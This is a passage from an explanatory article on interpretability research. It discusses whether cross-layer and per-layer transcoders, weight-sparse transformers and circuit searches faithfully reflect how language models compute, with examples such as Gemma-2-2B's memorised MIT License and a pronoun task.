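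For Google's Gemma-2-2B, the researchers used existing transcoders and calculated what share of the positive influence in each attribution graph came from features up to a given layer. With per-layer transcoders, this share grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the influence came from layers 0 and 1. The researchers give the number of prompts as 60 in their description and 45 in the results caption, and don't explain the difference. Different teams trained the two sets of transcoders, so this comparison is less controlled than the one in GPT-2.

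Both patterns would also appear if the cross-layer transcoder merged only genuine repetitions, because a merged feature counts towards the layer where it starts. The results are therefore weak evidence that steps have disappeared, but better evidence that a feature's depth in such a graph doesn't show where the model did the computation. Path length also depends on the type of transcoder. For one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report an average path of 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders for the same model.

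Gemma-2-2B, for example, has memorised the MIT License, a short software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One group promotes forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs.

When Lange and colleagues steered the verb-list features in the negative direction, the model predicted "selling" instead. Steering had a similar effect on a licence they had made up, so the features aren't specific to the memorised text. The features were active in 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of verbs and in none of 20 controls.

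The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph. The features for "sell" in that graph connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that respond to particular tokens or to almost anything. This suggests that the model simply reproduces the licence from memory, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that it uses what it has learned about grammar in general and adds a memorised correction.

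The steering results favour the second account because they come from Gemma itself, but they don't show how much the verb-list features normally contribute. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that the cross-layer graph could be right in this case and that the per-layer transcoders could have added steps that don't exist.

### Whether a missing step matters

When the team published an early version online, one reader pointed out that a single layer can compute the XOR formula and asked whether it matters that the transcoder does so. Lange replied that the transcoder is supposed to show how the original network solved the task, which it did in two steps, rather than produce perfect outputs.

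Another reader cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unusual inputs, and proposed testing the network on numbers other than 1 and −1. The simplified lookup table shows what could go wrong. For the input (1.5, −1.5, 1, 1), neuron $e$ gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the other first-layer neurons give 0, so $i$ is 2 − 1 = 1. The lookup entries give at most max(0, 3 − 3) = 0. The two methods agree on all 16 normal inputs but not on this one. (The trained transcoder has different weights, so it might not fail on the same input.)

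Lange thinks that correct predictions, even on unusual inputs, are not enough for faithfulness. Repeated addition and the multiplication method taught in school always give the same result for whole numbers, but they use different steps. Someone who only wants to predict a model's behaviour can reasonably ignore such a difference, but someone studying what each layer does can't, because the number of steps is part of what they want to know.

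A third objection was that the licence example may be just one missed feature. Lange answered that the training objective makes such omissions likely in general, and that the team was working on more examples. Goodfire's transcoder for GPT-2 small gives Lange's answer a little support. One of its features affected the predicted end year only when the start year was 1711, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table than like the neurons that compare years. But Goodfire had selected the features using a prompt with that year, which made it more likely to find narrow ones.

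*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that experiments on the original model, such as replacing Texas with California, provide a partly independent check. They are better at exposing a false step than a missing one, because researchers usually choose interventions from the features they can see in the graph.

### Memorising what the model computes

Per-layer transcoders can be unfaithful too. Chris Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained one on a single layer that replaces each number in its input with its absolute value. Two neurons per number are enough:

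$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The transcoder normally learned these same neurons. Olah then made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder now learned a feature specifically for that input, although the layer itself processes it like any other.

For example, the feature could add the first three numbers, subtract 2, replace a negative result with zero and write the answer to all three places. For the repeated input it gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each place, which is correct. Only one feature is active instead of three, so the penalty is lower. But if the first number rises to 1.1, the real layer changes only the first output, while this feature raises all three to 1.1.

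Olah found that such features depended on how often the input was repeated and how strongly training favoured sparse activity. He largely removed the memorised feature by penalising differences between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the real layer, but some of the other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't claim this penalty is the best solution.

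This failure could also affect the licence example. The MIT License appears in many software projects, so a transcoder's training data may well contain it many times. If so, the transcoder could memorise the text because that helps it meet its training objective, even where the model uses general grammar. This is another reason to doubt the cross-layer transcoder's account, in which the model relies purely on memorisation, although the same could happen with per-layer transcoders.

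Keeping the model's own neurons is one way to avoid a substitute's shortcuts. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that transcoders changed a model's predictions substantially more than a sparse selection of its neurons with trained corrections did. Ameisen and colleagues had found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but their neuron baseline only set weak activations to zero. The corrections in the 2026 paper were trained partly to preserve the model's predictions, which may explain some of the difference.

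### Models with very few connections

Researchers can also train a model whose own circuits are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

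They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it when every other node was fixed at its average activation. A node is a neuron or a single channel that a layer reads or writes. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

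The quotation-mark circuit has just 12 nodes and nine connections, and its two steps are easy to follow:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

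Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the result is high enough. In a simplified version, two open brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The unpruned model did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting this failure on unusual inputs is good evidence for the circuit.

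*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further, reporting that many single weights in weight-sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. Gao and colleagues have also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with maps between their activations, but describe those results as preliminary.

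### Circuits that the search creates

Even a circuit made of the model's real weights can be unfaithful. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have created the circuit by choosing which nodes to remove.

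Some nodes also changed their role when the rest of the network was missing. One was active on men's names in the full model but on women's names, with the opposite sign, in the circuit. An attention head that normally attends to the name spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still worked because the only signals the head copied came from names.

The clearest failure involved sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", where the next word should be "her". Drori ran the circuit search 100 times, using only sentences with one man and one woman. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that matches the first person's gender or the one that doesn't match the second's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun. Those circuits used the second rule, which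 can't be how the full model does it.

Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. His version also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller circuits but, he suspects, less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues had warned that their removal test was an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful than these circuits because the graphs' pruning method doesn't directly search for the right answer, but he hasn't tested this.

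A search like this can succeed by removing nodes whose effects happen to cancel in a useful way. A stricter test would remove many different combinations of the supposedly irrelevant parts, including those chosen to do the most damage. Shi and colleagues' method applies this idea to a model's weights, splitting them into simple components and training the split to withstand such removals. In a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, it found roughly the same number of active components whether the researchers allowed for few or many. But a search for damaging removals could still find components marked as unimportant whose removal changed the output drastically.
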